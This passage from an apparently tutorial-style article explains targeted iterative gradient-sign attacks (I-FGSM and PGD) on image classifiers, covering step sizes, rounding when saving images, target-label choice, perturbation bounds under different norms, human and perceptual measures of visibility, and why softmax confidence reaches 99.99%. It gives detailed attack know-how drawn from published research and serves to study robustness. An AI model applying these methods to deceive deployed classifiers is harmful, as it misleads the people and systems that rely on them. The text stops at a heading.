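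Stopping early saves computation and usually gives a smaller perturbation. It also leaves the image close to the border between two labels, where a slight further change can undo the result. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* takes advantage of this closeness by using a second attack, which can easily push the image back across the border to its correct label.

Running more iterations can also help the image fool other models. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue that targeted transfer had looked harder than it is because researchers usually ran only a few iterations. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, used 40 iterations as its standard for targeted attacks and then tried 100. Most of the attacks improved, and the review recommends running them until the success rate levels off. It adds that more iterations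 sometimes lower the success rate on the other model, and that an attacker can't know the best number in advance.

The loss can also rise from one iteration to the next, since each step relies on a linear approximation. A careful implementation stores the image with the lowest loss so far and returns it instead of the last one.

### Saving the result as an image file

An ordinary image file can store only whole-number pixel values. If the original pixel values, epsilon and the step size are all whole numbers, every image in the loop has whole-number pixel values too. With a step size of 1, therefore, saving the result in a lossless format such as PNG changes nothing. Saving it as a JPEG would alter the pixel values, because JPEG discards some detail.

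A step size of $\epsilon/T$ is often not a whole number. For most of their non-targeted experiments, Dong and colleagues used an epsilon of 16 and 10 iterations, which makes the step size 1.6. After 10 such steps, a pixel value has moved up or down by 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16, unless it reached the end of the legal range or had a slope of exactly zero at some step. Rounding turns these changes into 0, 3, 6, 10, 13 and 16. No value shifts by more than 0.4, and since epsilon is a whole number, rounding can't push any value outside the bound.

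Errors of this size matter little if they are unrelated to the direction of the attack. In the invented linear model with 268,203 inputs and weights of ±0.001, random rounding errors of up to half a level change the logit gap by about 0.0006 (one standard deviation), while the sign step changed it by 16.8. Such an error could remove the target label from an image that stopped just past the border, but not from one with a gap of several units.

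Rounding is much more harmful to attacks that seek the smallest perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues point out that rounding to 8 bits can defeat L-BFGS, the method Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. If every pixel value has changed by less than half a level, rounding restores the original image.

MathWorks code alters a photograph of a golden retriever so that the network SqueezeNet labels it a "great white shark", but the code classifies the unrounded image and converts it to 8 bits only for display. It also omits the clipping to the range from 0 to 255, so a white pixel value of 255 could rise to 260. The picture on the screen therefore differs slightly from the array that the network labelled as a shark. To show that an image file fools a classifier, one has to save the file, load it again and classify the loaded image.

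The MathWorks code also replaces the cross-entropy loss with the mean squared error between the network's output and the desired output, which is 1 for the shark and 0 for every other label. This weights the competing labels differently in the gradient, which may change some of its signs. The rest of the loop stays the same.

### Choosing the target label

The algorithm accepts any label as the target. In symbols, the least likely label that Kurakin and colleagues used as their target in 2016 is

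$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \, p(y \mid X)$$

where $p(y \mid X)$ is the classifier's confidence in label $y$ for the unaltered image. They called this the iterative least-likely class method. It is simply targeted I-FGSM with an automatic rule that sets the target once, at the start. For the car photograph the rule would pick "frog". It makes experiments repeatable, because anyone with the same model and image gets the same target, and it usually makes the attack harder than an average one. A different model may rank the labels differently, however, so the same photograph can get a different target on each model.

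Another common choice is a random label. Kurakin and colleagues included it in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* as an alternative to the least likely label for their single-step attack. Random targets give a better idea of typical difficulty, but they add noise. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) notes that a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane, and reports that random targets made its transfer results fluctuate. Using the same list of images and targets for every attack compared would remove much of this noise. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports results for random targets and for the most difficult targets separately.

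A real attacker would normally have a particular label in mind. The 2017 contest imitated this by supplying a target label with each image and awarding a point only if a competitor's classifier returned that label. Against classifiers that the entrants had not seen, the organisers' own 20-iteration attack scored 0.20 out of a possible 1 and the winning entry scored 0.40. The winning team had observed no transfer in targeted attacks, so it aimed at several widely used public models instead. Its score probably owes a good deal to competitors who had built their classifiers on those models.

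An attacker who would accept any of several labels can run the algorithm once for each label and keep the best result. This attacker's chance of success is therefore higher than the success rate measured for a single fixed target.

### Losing the correct label and reaching the target

The two early papers by Kurakin and colleagues report accuracy, the share of altered images that still get the correct label. An attack can succeed by this measure even if it misses its target label, so the papers don't directly show how often the target label comes out.

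In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues also ran the iterative least-likely-class attack on Inception v3. At an epsilon of 16, the classifier labelled only 0.7% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 29.5% after a single-step attack. It had already mislabelled 21.7% of the images before they were altered, and these still count as errors unless the attack happened to correct them. The figures don't show how many of the 99.3% of images mislabelled after the iterative attack received the attack's target label.

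According to the contest report, the targeted attack "almost always succeeds in hitting target class" with enough iterations. The report cites the 2016 paper for this, but the figures in that paper are again for accuracy. The statement turned out to be right, though the evidence comes from elsewhere.

Targeting the least-likely label does not always have an advantage when the aim is just to remove the correct one. In the same tests of Inception v3, Kurakin and colleagues found that the non-targeted iterative attack left 25.9% of images correctly classified, compared with 0.7% for the least-likely label. But when Dong and colleagues ran non-targeted I-FGSM on Inception v3 with the same epsilon and half as many iterations, it succeeded on all 1,000 of their images. They had chosen images that their models already classified correctly, which makes their result harder to achieve. The reason for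 the difference is unclear, so the advantage that Kurakin and colleagues found may come from details of their set-up.

Dong and colleagues also tested targeted attacks on seven ImageNet classifiers, four with ordinary training and three trained on adversarial examples. In each of seven runs, they set one classifier aside and attacked the other six together by averaging their logits. Epsilon was 48, three times as large as in their main experiments, and I-FGSM ran for 20 iterations. The table gives the percentage of images that received the target label.

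| Model set aside | FGSM on the six attacked models | I-FGSM on the six attacked models | I-FGSM on the model set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.5% | 99.6% | 9.0% |
| Inception v4 | 0.3% | 99.9% | 7.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 0.4% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1% | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on adversarial examples (first version) | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| Inception v3, trained on adversarial examples (second version) | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.4% |
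| Inception ResNet v2, trained on adversarial examples | 0.5% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

One FGSM step made the models predict the target label for 0.1% to 0.5% of images. A label picked at random from 1,000 would match the target 0.1% of the time, so FGSM did hardly better than chance. With the same epsilon and models, taking 20 smaller steps worked for at least 99.6% of images.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, since an epsilon of 48 is nearly a fifth of the pixel range. But a smaller epsilon would probably not have helped, because Liu and colleagues' one-step targeted attacks rarely produced the target label at any step size.

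I-FGSM did much worse on the models set aside. The ordinary models assigned the target label to 3.3% to 9.0% of images, and the models trained on adversarial examples did so for 0.1% to 0.4%. The momentum variant that the paper proposes did better on all seven models but stayed below 18%. Even with a perturbation large enough for most people to see, success was nearly certain only on the models whose gradients the attacker used.

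### Projected gradient descent

Many papers and programs call this loop projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues popularized the name in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where they used the attack both to test classifiers and to train more resistant ones. "Projected" means that after each step, the program replaces the image with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. When the constraint is a separate limit on each pixel value, clipping produces that nearest image, so line 9 of the program is already a projection.

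The usual difference is the starting point. I-FGSM starts from the original image, and PGD normally starts from a random point within the bound. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks for the PyTorch software, writes the start as

$$x'_0 = x + \mathcal{U}(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ stands for a random number between −epsilon and epsilon, drawn separately for each pixel value. To turn the program above into PGD, one replaces line 3 with this formula and clips the result to the legal pixel range. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) uses just such a targeted version: it lowers the cross-entropy loss for the target label by sign steps, projects after each one, and begins at a random point.

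In the two-pixel example, a single random start could do worse than starting from the original image. If the steps are very small, about 35% of random starting points lead to the corner (−1, 1) and the rest to (1, −1). The corner (−1, 1) has a gap of 3, and the slopes there are −2 for $u$ and 8 for $v$. Both push outwards against the bound, so an image that reaches this corner stays there, with a confidence of 95.3% for the target instead of 99.9%. Attackers who use random starts often run the loop several times and keep the best result.

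In real networks the choice of starting point seems to matter less than in this example. Mądry and colleagues ran non-targeted PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several handwritten digits and small colour photographs. For a given image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the final images were about as far apart as random points within the bound. So many different perturbations worked about equally well. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better ones. But the improvement that Chiang and colleagues got from random step sizes, on the same two kinds of image, suggests that better perturbations could still be found.

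With a random start, the final image generally has to be rounded before saving, even if the step size is 1, because the random numbers are fractions.

Writers use these names loosely. In their contest report, Kurakin and colleagues object that "projected gradient descent" already meant a much more general optimisation method, and that the older attacks project in the same way. MathWorks treats BIM and PGD as two names for one method, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* says that people often consider them identical despite their different starting points. In software, the random start can be a single setting, as it is in Torchattacks and in the library documented in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). With that setting off and the same loss, epsilon, step size and number of iterations, PGD under a per-pixel limit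 is I-FGSM.

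## The perturbation bound epsilon and the choice of norm

The attacker chooses epsilon before running I-FGSM. Epsilon limits which images the algorithm can reach, and therefore how high the target label's score can go.

### The box around an image

Clipping keeps each pixel value within an interval, and the intervals for all 268,203 values together form a box around the original image. I-FGSM can return any image inside this box, regardless of how it looks, but no image with even one pixel value a single level outside its interval.

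With an epsilon of 16, a mid-tone pixel value can take 33 whole-number values. If every pixel value is mid-tone, the box contains $33^{268203}$ images (a number with about 407,000 digits), and the attacker needs only one that gets the target label.

The box for an epsilon of 8 lies inside the box for 16, so the highest target confidence available in the box can't fall as epsilon grows. But an algorithm that searches badly may still reach a lower confidence in a larger box.

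### Converting between pixel scales

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues always give epsilon on the scale from 0 to 255. Other papers use the scale their programs use to store the image, so the same bound appears as a different number.

| Pixel scale | Epsilon of 4 | Epsilon of 8 | Epsilon of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
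| −1 to 1 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

Mixing up the last two scales halves or doubles the bound, and input normalisation can cause a larger error. Many ImageNet classifiers first normalise each colour by subtracting its mean over the training photographs and dividing by its standard deviation. The usual standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue, on the 0-to-1 scale. If a program applies a bound of 16/255 after this division, a red value can change by only 0.229 × 16 = 3.7 levels, and a green or blue one by 3.6. The classifier then looks harder to fool than it is, because the attack used less than a quarter of the stated epsilon.

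Clipping to the legal range can also go wrong when the image has been standardised. Standardised red values run from about −2.1 to 2.2. A program that clips them to between 0 and 1 raises every below-average value to the average, which erases the darker parts of the photograph.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) avoids both errors by perturbing the image first and standardising it afterwards. Line 5 of the I-FGSM program works the same way. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any slope, so the mistaken program still computes the right directions for its first step and gets only the step size and the limits wrong.

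### How success grows with epsilon

Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 at four values of epsilon, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly.

| Attack | Unaltered | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, least likely label | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
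| Iterative, non-targeted | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| One step, least likely label | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

Most of the loss in accuracy occurs at very small bounds. With the iterative least-likely-label attack, changing pixel values by at most 2 levels out of 255 lowers the classifier's accuracy by 55 percentage points. Raising the bound from 8 to 16 lowers it by only another 1.1 points, because few images are still classified correctly at 8.

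The table doesn't isolate the effect of epsilon, however, because the researchers' rule also raised the number of iterations, from two or three at an epsilon of 2 to 20 at an epsilon of 16. Some of the improvement may come from the extra iterations, and a longer run at an epsilon of 2 might have been more effective.

The same experiment recorded how often the correct label stayed among the classifier's five highest-scoring labels. For the iterative least-likely-label attack, this share fell from 49.3% at an epsilon of 2 to 7.8% at 8 and 4.4% at 16. So a larger bound pushed the correct label further down the list, even after the classifier had stopped choosing it.

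The damage from the one-step attack does not grow steadily with epsilon, because a long step relies on a gradient that is accurate only near the original image. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested non-targeted FGSM up to an epsilon of 128. Above 32, accuracy slowly fell close to zero. But at the largest bounds the noise makes the picture unrecognisable to people too, so we can learn little about the classifier from those errors. The non-targeted iterative attack stopped improving at an epsilon of about 48.

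A larger epsilon also allows a higher score. In the invented linear model with 268,203 inputs, each additional level of epsilon raises the logit gap by about 1.05. If the gap starts at −6.8, the target label overtakes its only rival at an epsilon of about 6.5. Its confidence is 83.4% at an epsilon of 8 and 99.996% at 16. Beyond 6.5, increasing epsilon raises the score without changing the predicted label. The gap in a deep network doesn't rise linearly, but the highest attainable score still can't fall as epsilon grows, because the larger box contains every image in the smaller one.

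### The best step under other norms

I-FGSM limits the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is one of a family. For a number $p$ of at least 1, the norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_i |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ this is the L2 norm, and with $p = 1$ it is the sum of the absolute changes. As $p$ grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the result, and the limit is the L-infinity norm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists 1, 2 and infinity as the most common choices of $p$.

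Each norm gives a different best step on the linear approximation of the loss. As in the derivation of FGSM, the attacker wants the sum $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$ to be as negative as possible, and under an L-infinity bound the answer is the sign step. Under an L2 bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i \;\geq\; -\|g\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2 \;\geq\; -\epsilon \|g\|_2$$

The sum reaches this limit only if the perturbation points exactly against the gradient and has length epsilon:

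$$\delta = -\epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Each pixel value now moves in proportion to its slope, so a value with a slope near zero hardly moves. In the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues use the non-targeted form of this step and extend the iterative attack to the L2 norm in a similar way. To adapt the I-FGSM program, one replaces the sign in line 8 with the normalised gradient. Line 9 then scales the perturbation down to length epsilon if it is longer than that, and then clips the image to the legal pixel range.

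Under an L1 bound, the limit is

$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i \;\geq\; -\max_i |g_i| \, \sum_i |\delta_i| \;\geq\; -\epsilon \max_i |g_i|$$

The attacker reaches it by spending the whole budget on the pixel value with the steepest slope.

A made-up image with three pixel values and slopes of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2 illustrates the difference. Every row uses a bound of 1 and ignores the legal pixel range.

| Norm | Best change to the three values | Predicted fall in the loss |
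|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | −1, +1, −1 | 1.1 |
| L2 | −0.86, +0.43, −0.29 | 0.7 |
| L1 | −1, 0, 0 | 0.6 |

A pixel value in a real image can move by at most 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so an L1 attacker has to spread a budget of 12 over at least 12 values to use all of it. The best linear step moves the value with the steepest gradient to the end of its range, then the next steepest, until the budget runs out. This produces a scatter of strongly altered points, and *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) notes that people can still see L1 perturbations on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests L1 attacks with a cap on the change to each value, which forces the attacker to spread the budget. It measures visual distortion separately, because spreading a change more widely doesn't necessarily make it harder to see.

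The L0 "norm" is the number of changed entries. It isn't a true norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't double the count. Some papers count pixels and others count the three colour values separately. An L0 bound doesn't limit how far a changed value moves, so on the linear approximation the attacker picks the values for which the slope times the available distance is largest and moves each to the end of its legal range. Such long moves make the linear approximation unreliable, and practical L0 attacks usually have to search among combinations of pixels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests L0 bounds for tasks in which each input is 0 or 1.

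### Why the numbers can't be compared across norms

If I-FGSM moves all 268,203 values by 16/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is

$$\tfrac{16}{255} \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 32.5$$

The next table compares this perturbation with a change to a single colour value, from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 16/255 | 0.063 | 32.5 | 16,828 | 268,203 |
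| One value moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change to one value is about 16 times as large as the change to all the values when measured by the L-infinity norm, but only about 1/32 as large when measured by the L2 norm. So an epsilon of 0.5 is very large as an L-infinity bound but very small as an L2 bound on a large photograph.

Bounds in different norms usually allow different sets of images, and neither set contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74, well outside an L2 bound of 0.5. But an L2 bound of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half the pixel range, which an L-infinity bound of 8/255 does not.

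The sign step is still reasonably efficient by the L2 measure. If the slopes follow a bell curve centered on zero, the predicted fall in the loss is about 80% of what the best L2 step of the same length would achieve. The sign step wastes some of its length on values with shallow slopes, but it keeps each change small.

### Looking for the smallest perturbation

I-FGSM keeps the perturbation within a fixed bound, epsilon, whereas minimum-perturbation attacks such as L-BFGS look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Carlini and colleagues describe two corresponding measures of how well a classifier resists attack, the average worst-case loss within epsilon and the average or median size of the smallest successful perturbation.

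Carlini and Wagner's attack also belongs to the minimum-perturbation type, as *Demiguise Attack* (2021) points out. In a targeted form, their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0 \right)$$

The second term penalises a perturbation while some other label has a larger logit than the target, and is zero once the target has the largest logit. A binary search finds a value of $c$ that makes the attack succeed without making the perturbation larger than necessary.

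DeepFool, another attack of this type, repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest border with another label and stops once it has crossed. In this basic form, both attacks end close to a tie between two labels, and so with a modest score. (Carlini and Wagner add a parameter that demands a larger lead.)

An attacker can also use I-FGSM to find a small perturbation by trying several values of epsilon. Dong, Fu and colleagues run a binary search in which each trial uses 20 iterations and a step size of 0.15 times epsilon. This search relies on the assumption that an attack that works at one epsilon also works at any larger one. That is true of a perfect attack but not always of FGSM, so for FGSM they start with a line search.

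Any method of searching for the smallest perturbation gives only an upper limit on its size, because a better attack might find a smaller one. For a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a median L2 size of 1.15 with its own non-targeted attack, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's. Testing with only the older attack would have made the classifier seem almost three times as hard to fool.

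If researchers know the smallest successful perturbation for every test image, they can work out how many images an attacker could cause to be misclassified at any epsilon, and so plot accuracy against epsilon instead of reporting one point. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends such curves. It found that 12 of 22 papers at three major conferences gave results for only one bound, and that researchers usually chose the bound without giving concrete reasons.

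### How visible the perturbations are

Kurakin and colleagues limited their later experiments to an epsilon of 16 because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they see them at all. *Demiguise Attack*, by contrast, describes the coloured noise from norm-based attacks as "very obvious to human perception". Neither statement includes a figure for how often people notice the noise.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how visible perturbations of ImageNet photographs were to people recruited online. Participants saw the original and altered images for one second each, in random order with a quarter-second blank between them, and then answered "same" or "different". For L-infinity attacks, they answered "different" for 7% of pairs at an epsilon of 2, 11% at 4 and 39% at 8, compared with 4.1% of pairs in which the images were identical. Perturbations with a bound of 4 are thus hard to notice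 even in a direct comparison, but people often notice those with a bound of 8.

The same study tested L2 bounds of 600, 1,200 and 2,400 on the 0-to-255 scale, and participants answered "different" for 8%, 12% and 51% of pairs. If the images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, these bounds correspond to typical changes of 1.5, 3.1 and 6.2 levels per value. After this conversion, the L2 and L-infinity results agree fairly well. But Laidlaw and colleagues made all these images using classifiers trained to resist the attack, and perturbations for an ordinary classifier may look different.

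People who see an adversarial image usually don't have the original to compare it with. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that describe images in words, tested how often people notice the changes in that case. Participants looked through 50 images, half of them altered, and marked each as clean or perturbed. Although they were looking for changes, they spotted only 27.4% of the altered images at an epsilon of 8 and 42% at 16. They also wrongly marked 6.9% of the clean images as perturbed in the test at 8 and 2% in the test at 16.

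The visibility of the noise also depends on the attack, even when epsilon is the same. In another test from the same paper, ten people each saw 40 images from four attacks, all with an epsilon of 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and 30% and 32% from the other two. All 40 images were altered and everyone had to pick half, so these percentages rank the attacks but aren't detection rates. None of the four attacks is plain I-FGSM.

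For the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats images altered by at most 8/255 as similar to the originals. At 16/255, some images look partly modified and others look unchanged.

### What a norm leaves out

Every norm in this family depends only on the sizes of the individual changes, not on their signs or positions. Adding 16 to every value of a mid-tone photograph makes it slightly brighter, while randomly adding or subtracting 16 at each value makes it grainy. Both perturbations have the same L-infinity, L2, L1 and L0 sizes, so no combination of these norms can be used to distinguish them.

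A harmless change to an image can have a large norm. If a picture 299 pixels high is black on the left and white on the right, moving the border one pixel sideways turns 299 pixels from black to white or the reverse, but a viewer would hardly notice. The change has an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 size of $\sqrt{299 \times 3} \approx 29.9$, nearly as large as when I-FGSM moves every value by 16/255. Making a photograph 20 levels brighter also takes it outside an L-infinity bound of 16, although its content stays clear.

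A small norm doesn't guarantee that two images look alike either. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in these norms may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. One reason, according to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), is that the norms treat all pixels equally, while people pay more attention to edges and to the main object.

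*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested the norms in a behavioural study and found that no $p$-norm, for $p$ from zero to infinity, fitted human perception. It also surveyed 32 publications, 27 of which used such norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception. The rest gave no justification.

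### Perceptual measures

Researchers therefore often add image-quality measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest pixel value with the average squared change. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* points out that PSNR is essentially the L2 norm in another form. If every value moves by 16 levels, the PSNR is about 24 decibels for any photograph that contains a white pixel, whatever the noise looks like.

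The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives its range as −1 to 1, with values near 1 for similar images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network. A program feeds both images through the network, rescales the outputs of several layers and joins them into a long list $\phi$. The distance between images $x_1$ and $x_2$ is then

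$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

LPIPS is zero for identical images. Because its network responds to patterns, not to isolated pixel values, LPIPS can distinguish a brighter photograph from a grainy one.

Two recent papers give LPIPS values for L-infinity attacks. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its attack with ordinary image processing. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, covers three bounds. The two papers' values may not be exactly comparable because LPIPS depends on the network used.

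| Source | Change to the image | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* | Near-lossless JPEG re-encoding | 0.006 |
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* | Attack, epsilon 8 | 0.067 |
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* | Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 |
| *RAID* | Attack, epsilon 8 | 0.09 |
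| *RAID* | Attack, epsilon 16 | 0.24 |
| *RAID* | Attack, epsilon 32 | 0.40 |

By this measure, an attack with an epsilon of 8 changes an image about as much as a slight crop does, and doubling epsilon to 16 more than doubles the distortion. In *RAID*, the SSIM also falls from 0.85 to 0.63 with this increase. The 2026 paper says that a minority of its perturbations are visible on close inspection, and *RAID* warns that a low LPIPS indicates low measured distortion but doesn't prove that people can't see the change.

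Studies disagree about how well LPIPS matches human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the average LPIPS distance of an attack and the share of people who noticed it. Even a network with random weights did better than the L2 norm. But *SCOOTER* (2025), which collected human ratings of images from six attacks not limited by a norm, concludes that no existing measure reliably replaces people. TOPIQ, the measure that agreed best with the ratings, rarely had a correlation above 0.3, and its correlation was near zero for three of the attacks.

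The results conflict less than they appear to, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared averages for whole attacks at different strengths, whereas *SCOOTER* compared individual images within an attack. A measure may distinguish strong attacks from weak ones but fail to identify which images look altered.

Perceptual measures can also be attacked, since most recent ones are neural networks. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that perturbations people don't notice can reverse a measure's ratings of which images are similar. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures because any one can give a different result from the others or be manipulated.

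### The bounds in common use

The usual L-infinity bounds for classifiers trained to resist attacks are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted these bounds for RobustBench, a public ranking of such classifiers, along with an L2 bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

Croce and colleagues took these bounds from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same for every image within the bound. This condition is weaker than requiring the noise to be invisible, since a photograph of a dog with visible noise should still be classified as a dog.

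The condition does rule out very large bounds. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used L-infinity bounds of 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on a simplified version of ImageNet, or about 32 and 64 levels, to produce visible changes. It notes that perturbations this large could change what an image shows. Its main tests used only 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005, little more than one level, on the simplified ImageNet.

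The bound for ImageNet is half the one for CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that ImageNet images have far more pixel values, so an attacker can add up more small effects with the same epsilon. The condition alone doesn't explain the difference, since large photographs stay recognisable under more noise than the ImageNet bound allows.

Researchers still use norm bounds, which match perception poorly, because they are precise and easy to check. Carlini and colleagues call them "highly limited" as a description of real attackers, who don't have to stay within any norm bound. But they argue that a classifier that fails within a small bound will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

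Papers on attacks often use a larger epsilon than papers on defences. Dong and colleagues used 16/255 for most of their non-targeted tests in 2017, and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* still used it in 2026. On ImageNet, that is four times the standard bound for defences, 4/255, so an attack's success rate at 16/255 is weak evidence about a classifier tested only at the smaller bound.

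## How the score for the wrong label reaches 99.99%

I-FGSM raises the target label's logit relative to the others while keeping the perturbation within the bound, and softmax converts the logits into percentages. Because softmax is exponential, a modest lead over the other logits is enough for a score of 99.99%.

### The logit gap behind a percentage

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_t}$ expresses the target's confidence in terms of its lead over each of the other labels:

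$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq t} e^{-(z_t - z_j)}}$$

Suppose the target has $k$ rivals with equal logits, so that its lead over each of them is the logit gap $m$. The sum is then $k e^{-m}$, and solving for the gap gives

$$m = \ln \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} + \ln k$$

For a score of 99.99%, the first term is ln 9,999, or 9.2. If there is only one rival label, the second term is zero and the gap is 9.2. If there are 999 equal rivals, the most an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labels can have, the second term is 6.9 and the gap is 16.1. Real rivals are unequal, so the gap is between these two values.

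| Confidence in the target | Gap with one rival | Gap with 999 equal rivals | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 9.1 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 11.5 | 0.010 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 13.8 | 0.0010 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 16.1 | 0.0001 |
| 99.999% | 11.5 | 18.4 | 0.00001 |

Adding another nine to the score requires increasing the gap by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Going from 99% to 99.99% takes about the same change in the logits as going from 1% to 50%. In the invented linear model with 268,203 inputs, each level of epsilon raises the gap by about 1.05, so a little over two levels add another nine.

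A score of "100.00%" is always rounded, because every rival class adds a positive amount to the softmax sum. A program that prints two decimals shows 100.00% for any score from 99.995% upwards, which requires a gap of 9.9 with one rival or 16.8 with 999 equal ones. The computer also rounds the numbers it stores. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $1 + e^{-m}$ becomes exactly 1 once the gap $m$ exceeds about 16.6, so the stored confidence is also exactly 1.

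This rounding can hide very large differences between logits. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox until the network ResNet-50 labelled it "radio", and then continued the attack. Three of the resulting images all had a confidence of 1, but their highest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The same network gave no photograph in ImageNet's validation set a logit above about 52, and its highest for "radio" was about 23. The attack followed the raw gradient with no limit on the perturbation, so I-FGSM with an epsilon of 16 may not reach such values.

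### Why the score keeps rising after the label changes

The classifier's prediction changes to the target label when the logit gap passes zero. If one rival label has a much higher logit than the others, the target's confidence is then about 50% and the loss is about 0.69. A larger gap still lowers the loss, so I-FGSM keeps widening it until the iterations run out, as it did in the two-pixel example.

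On real photographs, the target label often appears early in the attack. Carlini and Wagner ran targeted I-FGSM against Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a step size of about one level, and searched for the smallest epsilon that produced the target label. For randomly chosen targets, the attack succeeded on 99% of the images with an average epsilon of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.6 levels. For the least likely of the labels they tried, it succeeded on 98% with an average of 0.03, or about 7.7 levels. An attacker who allows 16 levels can therefore typically use half or more of that bound to raise the score after the target label appears.

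In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019), Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve used plain targeted I-FGSM to make 1,000 adversarial examples on ResNet-50, with full access to the network and 100 iterations for each example. The average confidence jumped to 100% after only a couple of iterations, while the average highest logit kept rising. The paper doesn't give the epsilon for this test. Researchers still used ResNet-50, an old network, to test attacks in 2026.

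Attacks that stop at the border between two labels, such as DeepFool, give much lower scores. The two labels are about equally probable there, so each scores about 50% if they share almost all the probability, and less if other labels also have a substantial share.

Some versions of I-FGSM stop early too. *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* (Li, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) notes that the most popular attack packages try to keep distortion small, so their images often end up very close to the decision boundary. With this kind of stopping rule, I-FGSM needed only one or two steps against one of the paper's networks.

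### The gradient shrinks but the steps do not

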